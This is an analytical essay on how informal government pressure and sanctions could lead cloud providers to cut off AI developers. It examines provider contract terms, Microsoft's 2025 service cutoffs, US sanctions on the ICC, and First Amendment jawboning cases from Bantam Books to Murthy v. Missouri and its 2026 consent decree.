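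A shutdown during a training run erases whatever the chips hold in memory. The developer loses the work done since it last saved a copy, which may be minutes or hours of computing. Even a partial suspension can halt the whole run, because the chips in a large run usually have to work in step. To restart, the developer has to load the saved copy and check that the run continues properly. It may have to use different chips if the provider has given the old ones to another customer.

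A developer that runs its model at two cloud providers can redirect users within minutes if the model goes down at one, provided the other has enough spare chips. If those chips are a different make, the developer must already have adapted its software to them.

Suspension normally leaves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in storage, but the developer may be unable to access them. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and fully deletes it about 30 days later, though it can delete files in cloud storage much sooner. AWS makes customers responsible for their own backups.

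Backing up weights is easy compared with everything else here. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which can be copied in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. A full saved copy of a training run also includes the optimiser's state, the running averages that guide each adjustment. It may be seven times as large and take around three hours to copy. Google's 24 hours would be ample for either. A petabyte of training data would take more than nine days, and the customer would still need replacement chips.

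### Which clouds developers depend on

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose standard terms appear above, are three of Anthropic's four main cloud suppliers. Google, which develops the Gemini models, owns a large cloud, so it is much less exposed than Anthropic to an outside host's decisions.

Anthropic probably does not buy cloud services on standard terms, however. Google's website terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate offline version, and even under the standard terms, a signed order form takes precedence over most of the agreement. AWS's Service Terms also refer to customers that have another agreement governing their use of the service. These negotiated contracts mostly stay private. AWS's standard agreement bars customers from making public statements about it, and a negotiated one may well do the same.

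Anthropic's published commitments give the sums and the main suppliers, but outsiders can't tell from them when a supplier may suspend service. A developer committing tens of billions of dollars to a provider probably wouldn't let that provider drop it on 30 days' notice for no reason. Longer notice and a firmer right to cure also seem likely. Providers have less room to compromise on legal compliance and security, since they could not safely promise to keep running a workload that broke the law. It isn't public whether these contracts keep AWS's phrase "requests of governmental entities," which is the detail that matters most for informal pressure.

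### A developer with three providers

Suppose a developer trains its next model on AWS and serves its current one from Google Cloud, which handles 60 per cent of its users' requests, and Azure, which handles the rest. Its contracts with all three use the providers' standard terms. A federal department then emails the three providers and asks them to stop working with the developer, without citing any law.

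AWS could act first by treating the email as a request from a governmental entity and sending a termination notice, which takes effect when AWS sends it, whether or not anyone reads it. The training run could end the same day. If all the saved copies were at AWS, the developer would have no contractual right to retrieve them. If AWS instead terminated for convenience, the run could continue for 30 days, and the developer would then have another 30 days to retrieve its data, as long as it had paid its bills.

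Google would need a reason of its own to move quickly. If it found a violation of its acceptable-use policy, it could ask the developer to correct it and suspend service the next day, or rely on the list of restrictions and suspend service the same day. Without a violation, it would have to give 30 days' notice. Microsoft would have to identify a breach under the 2019 terms, would normally warn the developer first, and could suspend only as much of the service as the breach required.

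If AWS acted alone, the public would notice nothing, because the current model would keep running on Google Cloud and Azure, but work on the next model would suffer. If Google followed on Tuesday, all the traffic would move to Azure, where the developer has enough chips to handle 40 per cent of it. The developer would have to ration use, switch some users to a smaller model or turn people away at busy times until it found more capacity. The service would stop completely only if Microsoft also acted.

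The developer could reduce the damage beforehand by copying its saved training state from AWS to Google storage each day. If AWS then cut it off, it would lose at most about a day of training, plus the time it took to find another large block of chips. In a tight market that search could take months, and the providers most likely to have the chips would include the two that had received the same email.

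## Microsoft's service cutoffs in 2025

In 2025 Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military unit's cloud services and suspended an Indian oil refiner's accounts. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also lost a Microsoft email account that year, though sources still disagree about who disconnected it. Press reports led to the Israeli cutoff, and sanctions law led to the other two. None of these customers was an AI developer, but the Israeli unit lost AI services.

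### The Israeli defence unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The calls allegedly came from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, describes the three outlets' work as a joint investigation.

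Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm. The company said its standard terms of service prohibited this type of use. On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions held by Israel's Ministry of Defense, including specific cloud storage and AI services.

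The reviewers did not look at the stored calls because, according to Smith in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. They relied on Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not see under its privacy commitments.

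A host that rents chips to an AI developer has a similar problem. It can see how much computing the developer buys, but may not know what the model is for unless it opens the developer's files. Without looking at them, it would depend on outsiders for allegations of misuse, which could come from a government official as easily as from a newspaper.

The cutoff was narrow. Smith said it did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region. According to a Verge report that TechYes reposted, the Microsoft worker campaign No Azure for Apartheid said the "vast majority" of the Israeli military contract remained intact.

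Microsoft's cutoff may also have come too late to stop much. Within days of the article, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands, according to a Guardian extract posted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC). Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The unit effectively had seven weeks from the first public accusation, with a public review as further warning, while Amazon gave Parler about 31 hours to leave.

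Microsoft employees had also been protesting the company's work for Israel, and a dozen lost their jobs or were arrested after protests, according to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by The New Arab. The campaigners linked the cutoff to their sit-in in Smith's office less than a month earlier. The review had already begun by then, so the sit-in cannot have prompted it, but it may well have affected how far Microsoft went. No public evidence suggests that a government official asked for the cutoff.

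Smith said Microsoft had discussed the decision with the ministry. There seems to be no public record of a lawsuit, and a customer that had already moved its data would have had little reason to bring one.

### Nayara Energy and overcompliance

Nayara Energy had much less warning. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned the company, which is backed by the Russian oil producer Rosneft, as part of measures over Russia's war in Ukraine. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within ten days.

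Nayara employees lost Outlook email and Teams messaging, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The company turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, to keep communicating. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara also said Microsoft was restricting the company's access to its own data and tools, although it had fully paid for its licences.

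Nayara's 400,000-barrel-a-day refinery was cutting back at the time. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions, so Microsoft does not seem to have been the cause.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and announced the suit on 28 July. By the end of the month, its lawyer had told the court that Microsoft had restored the services. ThePrint reports that the court recorded the immediate grievance as resolved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns, and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

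The court apparently never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services, although Nayara described the outcome as a ruling in its favour, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) did the same in its headline. The suit may still have prompted Microsoft to restore them, since it would otherwise have had to defend the suspension before a judge in a country where it has many other customers. Nayara was back online within days of suing, whereas Parler waited ten days and then lost its request for an injunction.

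The two companies never publicly settled whether the sanctions required the cutoff. Nayara argued that no Indian or US law required it, and that Microsoft had acted solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the EU measures, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). But EU sanctions can also bind a US company, since they generally cover business done at least partly in the EU. They could apply to Microsoft if it served Nayara through a European subsidiary or from servers in Europe, but it is unclear whether it did.

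The best evidence for Nayara's view is that Microsoft resumed service while the sanctions were still in force, which suggests that they had not required a complete suspension. Microsoft may instead have found a lawful way to serve Nayara from outside the EU. In either case, it apparently cut off service before working out what the sanctions allowed.

*Het Internationaal Strafhof* (2025), a letter from two Dutch ministers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, defines overcompliance as going further than sanctions require. Companies overcomply because wrongly keeping a customer may expose their managers to prosecution, whereas wrongly dropping one loses them only that customer's fees and perhaps a lawsuit. Under the US sanctions on ICC officials, the maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against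 the ICC*, published by Justice Info.

Vague rules make overcompliance more likely. Zoé Paris of the Coalition for the International Criminal Court told Justice Info that her group asks itself daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean. A senior staffer at one US human rights organisation told the AP that employees there had stopped answering emails from court officials for fear of provoking the Trump administration.

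Overcompliance therefore lets a government stop more than it ordered, without an official having to ask. It is also hard to challenge, because the government can truthfully say it never required the extra cuts and the company can say it was obeying the law. A cloud provider that received an order about one of a developer's models might suspend the whole account for the same reasons.

### The prosecutor's email account

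On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions over ICC investigations of Americans and of allies' citizens. The court's judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The first person the US sanctioned under the order was Karim Khan, then the ICC's chief prosecutor. (The court's member states removed Khan in July 2026 over allegations of sexual misconduct, as Quell, Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations*, report. Khan had denied them.)

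The order threatened fines and prison for anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support". Citing ICC staff, the AP reported on 15 May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft did not respond to the AP before publication.

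Microsoft's later denials are compatible with it having disconnected Khan while it kept serving everyone else at the court. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the ICC since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Smith told journalists much the same in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

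Microsoft went further in February 2026, when Hugh Milward, its vice-president of corporate affairs in the UK, told British MPs that terminating the account was "the ICC's decision", not Microsoft's. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that the MPs were sceptical. Martin Wrigley put it to Milward that Microsoft had been required to follow the sanction and had cut Khan off. Milward began his answer with "We did", then said that the ICC could switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament's digital service can.

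Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct Milward's evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so the claim that the court alone took the decision is hard to rely on. The claim is technically plausible because organisations normally manage their own staff accounts. But even if an ICC administrator closed the account, the court may have done so only because Microsoft faced criminal penalties for serving Khan. Who closed the account would matter a great deal in a contract dispute, because a customer can hardly sue its host for disabling a user that the customer itself disabled.

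It is also unclear how quickly the disconnection happened. It came at some point between the February sanctions and the AP's report in May, after talks that Microsoft says began in February. It apparently affected only one person's access, and the order arguably required that much, so it is a weaker example of overcompliance than Nayara.

Microsoft did have contact with officials in this case, though it describes this as an attempt to limit the damage. In Microsoft's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst 26/5* (2025), an email to a Dutch senator, a government-affairs director at the company wrote that the planned sanction had originally been much broader, that the Dutch government had helped to narrow it, and that Microsoft had held similar talks in Washington. According to the email, the narrower sanction allowed Microsoft and others to keep serving the court. Microsoft had an interest in telling Dutch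 politicians this, but the account is believable, since under a wider sanction Microsoft would have lost a customer and many others would have been alarmed.

Khan's practical recourse was to find another email provider. Court staff and consultants from the US challenged the sanctions in three lawsuits, arguing that the order infringed their freedom of expression. One plaintiff, the prosecution lawyer Eric Iverson, won temporary protection from prosecution in May 2025, but Quell notes that any other American at the court who wanted the same protection would have to file a separate complaint.

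### Efforts to depend less on US clouds

The email story caused particular alarm in the Netherlands, which hosts the ICC and uses a lot of Microsoft software. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bontenbal, Krul en Boswijk* (2025), the Dutch government would neither confirm nor deny that Microsoft had closed the account on US orders. It condemned the sanctions but accepted that the US has jurisdiction over American companies. The government thought full digital autonomy for Europe was impossible and undesirable, and expected that reducing the riskier dependencies would take years. The Dutch tax authority knew of no comparable integrated European alternative to Microsoft 365, the company's office software, and thought installing one would take several years, according to a government answer carried by 1848, a Dutch parliamentary information service.

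In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source software developed by a German public company. Office software is probably easier to replace than the prosecutor's evidence system, which includes storage from a Boston company and a cloud platform from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million. The prosecutor's portal for submitting evidence uses AI to sort submissions and runs on infrastructure that Microsoft helped to build. In 2026 Justice Info found that the court was still using Microsoft products and that outsiders could not tell how much it had replaced.

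Microsoft has tried to reassure its foreign customers. In April 2025 it offered to keep a copy of its source code in a secure vault in Switzerland, according to NL Times. The newspaper quoted a Dutch critic who saw no use in this for customers. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft would defend government customers in US courts, and that some workloads could run for a time on Azure Local, a version of its cloud that works while disconnected.

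Azure Local seems the more useful of these in an emergency. Milward also said that Microsoft's data centres in Britain are "not on wheels". But a US company must obey US sanctions law wherever its buildings are, so local machines offer little protection if an American company still controls them.

The dispute became far more serious on 9 October 2026, when the US sanctioned the ICC as an institution. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters. The US issued temporary licences that exempt some dealings. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), warns that the US can withdraw the licences at any time, and expects companies to start leaving anyway. He cites a court official's estimate that over 90 per cent of the ICC's work relied directly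 or indirectly on US companies at the start of 2025.

Europe's main legal response would be the EU Blocking Statute, which can forbid EU companies to comply with particular foreign sanctions and expose them to fines if they do. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the European Commission in November to activate the statute for the ICC before the licence expires. The Dutch ministers had promised in 2025 to push for this if new US sanctions seriously threatened the court's work, though they warned it would put the court's suppliers in a difficult position.

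Sexton doubts that the statute would work, because a European bank that had to choose between an EU fine and losing access to the US financial system would usually pay the fine. The statute would also do little about Microsoft's American parent company, which would still have to obey the US order.

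## The Supreme Court's tests in NRA v. Vullo and Murthy v. Missouri

Any company can look up the penalties for violating the US sanctions on the International Criminal Court. When an official sends a letter or makes a call, the message often names no penalty, so a court has to decide whether it was a threat and whether it caused what the company did next. The Supreme Court addressed threats in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) and *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), and causation in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). A federal appeals court addressed both in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), whose facts are the closest of the four to a cloud cutoff.

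### Rhode Island's book lists

Rhode Island created its commission in 1956 "to encourage morality in youth" and gave it power mostly to investigate and publicise, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *American Constitutionalism*. The commission's lists of objectionable books, and the police visits that followed, persuaded at least one distributor to stop circulating the books rather than face "some sort of a court action". In its notices, the commission had told the distributor that cooperating would "eliminate the necessity" of recommending prosecution.

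The publishers sued, although the commission had dealt only with the distributor. The commission replied that it only urged booksellers to act and advised them of their legal rights. The Court ruled 8–1 for the publishers. It found that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, because it had reasonably taken the notices as threats. Officials may not threaten legal sanctions to suppress speech they dislike, even if someone else would have to impose them.

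The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* describes the ruling more narrowly, as requiring states to provide procedural safeguards before they declare books obscene. Later courts have relied on the broader rule, under which a cloud customer is in the publishers' position and can sue an official who spoke only to its host.

### The sheriff's letter to Visa and Mastercard

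Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, had already sued Craigslist, which ran adult ads like Backpage's, and lost in 2009. Instead of suing Backpage, he went after the companies that handled its payments. Posner (2015), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, called this approach "suffocation".

On 29 June 2015 Dart wrote to the chief executives and boards of Visa and Mastercard on his office's stationery. He asked them to "cease and desist" from letting their cards pay for ads on sites like Backpage, cited the federal money-laundering statute, and told them to name a contact within a week. Mastercard stopped almost at once and Visa followed. Two days after the letter, Dart's office announced that his "demand" had compelled both companies to cut ties. The companies had stopped payments for every ad on the site, although adult ads were only one of eleven categories.

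Backpage asked for a preliminary injunction against Dart. The trial judge, John Tharp, agreed that the companies could reasonably have read the letter as a threat, but he doubted that the threat had caused the cutoff. He thought Dart might merely have reminded them that they did not want their brands associated with sex ads. Visa had sworn that it never perceived a threat.

The Seventh Circuit reversed. Posner thought the companies had obviously dropped Backpage because of Sheriff Dart. They had known for years what the site carried, and private citizens had complained to them without result, yet they cut it off within days of hearing from him. Posner asked why, if they had "independent business reasons", they had not acted on them earlier. He gave Visa's sworn statement little weight because an executive would hardly admit to being afraid of Dart. But in an internal email, a Visa employee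 wrote that the messages from Dart's office "could easily be taken for blackmail".

Posner also worried that Tharp's approach would let almost any coerced cutoff pass as voluntary. An official could combine a threat with a moral denunciation, and the company would then explain that it had acted on principle.

The sums involved help explain why Visa and Mastercard gave in to a county sheriff, since losing Backpage as a customer cost them very little and an investigation might have cost them a great deal. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was about $135 million, while the two companies had combined net revenue of more than $22 billion. Even if they had kept every dollar Backpage took in, it would have been about 0.6 per cent of their revenue.

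I find Posner's reasoning less convincing where he counts bad press, along with legal liability, among the pressures that made the companies give in. Dart's communications director had warned Visa of a coming press conference and said its tone would depend on whether Visa cut ties. But officials may criticise a company in public, and another appeals court doubted in 1991 that an effort to embarrass a company violates anyone's First Amendment rights if the government threatens no sanction. Dart can't rely on this objection because he also raised the possibility of prosecution, but an official who threatened a cloud provider only with embarrassment could.

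The court temporarily barred Dart from making further threats on 16 November, 20 weeks after his letter, and set out the terms of a preliminary injunction two weeks later. The injunction prohibited him from taking any action, "formal or informal", to coerce or threaten companies into denying Backpage financial services, and required him to send the order to everyone who had received his letter. The court did not order Visa and Mastercard, which were not defendants, to resume service to Backpage.

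### New York's regulator and the NRA

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which can investigate and fine insurers and banks. She asked the courts to dismiss the NRA's lawsuit before either side had gathered evidence, so the judges had to assume the NRA's allegations were true.

In October 2017 Vullo began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance programme that the NRA offered its members. It covered legal costs after a member used a gun, and it broke New York law by also covering some intentional crimes. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, and several companies publicly cut ties with the NRA. The chairman of Lockton, which administered the policies, called the NRA to say that Lockton would do the same. The NRA says he was distraught and said privately that he feared "losing [its] license" in New York.

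Two days after that call, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and allegedly offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back its NRA business. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review any relationship with the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". The same day, she and Governor Andrew Cuomo issued a press release urging them to follow companies that had already stopped doing business with the NRA.

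In May, Lockton paid $7 million and the insurer Chubb paid $1.3 million to settle with Vullo's department. They also agreed not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones. Lloyd's paid $5 million that December.

The Second Circuit dismissed the case because it found the letters even-handed in tone and saw the Lloyd's meeting as ordinary enforcement. On 30 May 2024 a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed, because the lower court had judged each event separately. An insurer will read a polite letter about reputation differently if its regulator has just offered it leniency for dropping the same customer.

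Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must allege that an official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action, and that the official made the threat to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. The NRA had alleged both, so its claim could proceed. The Supreme Court left qualified immunity open for the Second Circuit to reconsider, and the Second Circuit dismissed the suit on that ground in 2025.

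### How courts recognise a threat

Sotomayor endorsed four factors that lower courts already used, though only as guideposts:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company
- whether the company perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

No factor decides a case alone. The Second Circuit had called the last factor perhaps the most important, but Vullo herself conceded that a threat need not be explicit. Authority makes a threat more believable, which Sotomayor illustrated by comparing a strongly worded letter from the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan with the same letter from an out-of-state school board. But Dart lost even though he had no authority over the card companies. As evidence of how the threat was perceived, Lloyd's board minutes recorded that the investigation had turned the gun issue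 into a "regulatory, legal, and compliance matter". A similar record in a cloud host's files could help an AI developer show that the host felt threatened.

Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that the factors might not always help. He suspected they had contributed to the Second Circuit's mistake by encouraging it to break the evidence into pieces. Bambauer would prefer a more explicit test with three parts: the threat, the official's authority to justify it, and the official's power to carry it out. Separating authority from power helps in cloud cases because a department that buys a lot of computing may have no authority over which AI developers a provider serves, yet it can decline to renew the provider's contracts.

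Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn't Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* (2024) criticises the decision for leaving the line between persuasion and coercion unclear. The criticism is fair, but Vullo's alleged offer was so blunt that the Court did not need to draw the line precisely. The Court has also had few chances to do so. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, counts *Vullo* as only its second decision on the merits in a jawboning case, 61 years after *Bantam Books*.

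### Pressure on business relationships

Vullo argued that she had regulated insurance, not speech. Sotomayor answered that the Rhode Island commission had also interfered with a business relationship, between a distributor and its publishers, and that Dart had interfered with one between a website and its payment companies. She repeated Posner's comparison of this tactic to killing a person by cutting off his oxygen supply instead of shooting him. Vullo allegedly knew that the NRA depended on insurance and financing to spread its message.

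An official can therefore suppress speech by targeting something the speaker needs, even if that thing carries no speech. An AI developer needs computers at least as much as the NRA needed insurance. If an official got a host to cut off a developer because of public remarks by the developer's chief executive, the developer would not have to prove that its model's output, or a training run, counted as speech.

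Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but wanted courts to separate two kinds of claim. In a censorship claim, the official stops a company from distributing someone's speech, as in *Bantam Books*. In a retaliation claim, the official harms someone in another way because of what they have said. Jackson thought the NRA's case fitted retaliation better, since nobody claimed that an insurance policy was speech. A claim over a halted training run would probably also fit retaliation better, because an unfinished model has not yet produced any output for the public.

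The difference affects what the developer has to prove. Officials routinely coerce people lawfully by enforcing laws, so a retaliation claim depends heavily on motive. Under the test that Jackson thought might apply, the plaintiff must show that a wish to punish speech was a substantial or motivating factor. The official can then try to prove that they would have taken the same action anyway. If a department had a documented security concern about a model before the chief executive criticised it, the developer could trace the cutoff to the department's letter and still lose on motive.

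### Why the plaintiffs in Murthy lost

*Murthy* involved many more officials, companies and events than *Vullo*. During 2021, White House officials repeatedly pressed Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, to remove or limit posts they considered misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. One official told Facebook that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In public, President Biden said platforms were "killing people", and officials mentioned antitrust reform and changes to Section 230, which protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

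Other agencies were milder. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) alerted platforms to false claims and flagged example posts, and the platforms often asked it to check specific claims. The FBI warned of a possible Russian leak of hacked material before the 2020 election. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded reports of false election posts, usually stating that it would neither reward nor punish a platform for its response.

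Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued dozens of officials and agencies. In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, barred many of them from even encouraging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit narrowed his order to coercion and significant encouragement. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because none of the plaintiffs had shown standing to seek an injunction.

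Justice Amy Coney Barrett began by noting that the platforms had restricted the posts and were not defendants. A court generally cannot remedy an injury caused by the independent choice of someone outside the case. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the platforms would react predictably to officials' actions. Because they wanted an order covering future conduct, they also had to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to at least one of the officials they had sued.

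Past restrictions could be evidence of that risk, but only if the plaintiffs could trace them to the officials. The Fifth Circuit had reasoned that a government pressure campaign had at least partly caused platforms to restrict speech. Barrett rejected this as too general. She required a plaintiff to show that a particular official had pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's speech on that topic.

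Most of the plaintiffs' examples failed this test. Martin Kulldorff, a doctor who questioned COVID-19 policy, complained of restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn, but the White House messages he relied on were exchanged with Facebook. The record contained no evidence that the White House had contacted LinkedIn. The states pointed to Facebook's treatment of a Louisiana legislator's post but never said when it happened. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed the FBI for a Twitter restriction, but Twitter had applied a rule about private intimate images, and the account it suspended belonged to his brother.

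Even where everything matched, Barrett asked whether the platform had its own reasons to act. Facebook had announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before the White House began communicating with it. Platforms sometimes told officials that the posts those officials had flagged broke no rule. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the strongest evidence, with one or two plausible links between official requests and Facebook's actions. But Facebook had begun reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House was involved.

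Barrett was willing to assume that Hines could trace some past harm to the government, but Hines still had to show that such harm was likely to recur. By the time she joined the suit in August 2022, the White House's messages about COVID-19 had become infrequent. Facebook was also free to keep any rule it had adopted under pressure, so an order against the officials would probably not have restored her posts.

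The Court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully. Barrett corrected several of Doughty's factual findings, including one that Facebook had agreed to censor posts that broke none of its rules, but she wrote that the justices had not reached the merits.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile given that the cases were at different procedural stages. The Regulatory Review's *After Murthy v. Missouri, Diffuse Jawboning Remains Murky* notes that the *Murthy* plaintiffs had already obtained evidence from the government and needed a "clear showing" of standing. The NRA needed only plausible allegations. Its complaint also concerned one official and, as Bambauer points out, one issue.

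### The dissent and its critics

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Gorsuch, would have ruled for Hines. He focused on her, Facebook, and officials at the White House and the Surgeon General's office. He thought it was enough that restrictions on people like her were a predictable effect of the officials' pressure. He relied on a 2019 case in which the Court let New York challenge a census question about citizenship without identifying which households would refuse to answer because of it.

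Alito's best evidence came from a Facebook employee, who wrote after Biden's "killing people" remark that the company had "bigger fish" to fry with the administration, such as a dispute with Europe over data transfers, and should look for ways to seem responsive. Facebook tightened its rules the next month. Alito argued that Facebook's refusal of some requests did not prove it had made all its other changes freely. He also thought it silly to assume that a threat expires because nobody repeats it. He compared the case with *Vullo* and warned that officials would learn that a sophisticated enough campaign of coercion "may get by".

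Barrett replied that Alito had drawn connections that Hines never claimed. She wrote that the census evidence had been clear, while the Facebook evidence was murky because the company had targeted posts like Hines's before the White House got involved. She added that Alito devoted only one paragraph of his long account to events in 2022, the year Hines sued.

I think Alito is more persuasive about rules than about individual posts. An official who gets a company to write a new rule can affect thousands of people without mentioning any of them, and a test that requires each person's name or topic to appear in the official's emails could miss that effect. Barrett partly accepted this in a footnote, writing that Hines could trace her injury to the White House if Facebook kept removing her posts under a rule it had adopted at the White House's behest. A request for an injunction would still fail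 if the officials had stopped pressuring the company, but a claim for money would not fail for that reason.

In Stanford Law School's *The Supreme Court's Jawboning Decision*, a conversation with Evelyn Douek, Genevieve Lakier accuses Alito of inconsistency because he wrote *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, on which Barrett relied heavily. That 2013 decision denied standing to people who feared government surveillance. Alan Morrison, of George Washington University's law school, says more broadly that justices should apply standing rules consistently and not object to them only when they want to decide the case. This is a good criticism of Alito, but it does not show that Barrett's test is right for informal pressure, which officials can easily hide.

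Commentators disagree about how much *Murthy* changed. Truth on the Market's *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (2024) argues that the ruling made censorship through private companies much harder to challenge. Techdirt's *Murthy Decision Should Not Foreclose Cases Against Actual First Amendment Violations* (2024) replies that the Court mostly applied existing precedent and left room for better-supported claims. Techdirt seems to have been right, since plaintiffs in later suits over immigration-enforcement apps and groups have met the standing test.

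Commentators also disagree about whether the Court said anything about free speech in *Murthy*. It said "very little," according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Bambauer considers the standing analysis to be, in substance, an assessment of the merits, and *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (Dorf on Law, 2024) takes a similar view. This view is partly right, because evidence that a platform made its own decision weakens both the claim of coercion and the claim to standing. But an official can make an unlawful threat that a company ignores, and a mild request can cause a cutoff without being unlawful.

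The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Small Step Towards Ending Jawboning and a Big Need for Disclosure* argues for making officials' contacts with platforms public. Under Barrett's test, disclosure would help plaintiffs more than a clearer definition of coercion, because they cannot link an official to a cutoff if they never learn that the official contacted the provider.

### The 2026 settlement

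The lawsuit continued after the Supreme Court's decision because the justices had ruled only on the injunction. In November 2024 Doughty let the plaintiffs ask for more evidence about their standing. Donald Trump returned to office two months later and signed an order accusing the previous administration of censorship, so the plaintiffs were now suing a government that largely agreed with them. One of them, Jayanta Bhattacharya, withdrew to become director of the National Institutes of Health, a defendant in the case.

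The parties' *Consent Decree*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, is dated 23 March 2026. Its injunction binds the Surgeon General, the CDC, CISA and their employees for ten years from the court's approval. Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that Judge Doughty has approved the decree.

The three agencies may not threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove or limit protected speech, unless the law authorises it. They also may not unilaterally direct or veto the platforms' moderation decisions. They may still give platforms information and say that a post is wrong. These limits are close to those in *Vullo* and narrower than Doughty's 2023 order, which also covered mere encouragement.

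The injunction covers only posts by Hines, Hoft, the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, and officials and agencies of the two states acting in their official roles. It does not bind the White House, whose staff had sent the most aggressive messages. A plaintiff who spots a violation must give the agency at least 15 business days to fix it before going to court. The judge can then only order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and declare it void, which may happen weeks after the platform removed the post.

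The decree settling *Missouri v. Biden* is not an admission on any issue of law or fact, apart from what it states explicitly. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) overstated the settlement by announcing that it "concludes" that the government censored Americans. The decree quotes Trump's accusation at length, but no court has made a final ruling that the accusation was true. In 2023, Doughty and the Fifth Circuit found that some officials had probably coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms, but those findings were preliminary, and the Supreme Court then reversed on standing. An AI developer could not enforce the decree, and its terms do not mention cloud providers.

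### One provider, one customer, one letter

If a federal department writes to one cloud provider about one AI developer, and the provider drops the developer two days later, Barrett's test is much easier to meet than it was in *Murthy*. The developer can name the official, the company and the subject, and can show that the letter came before the cutoff. Dart's letter to the card companies would have met the test for the same reasons.

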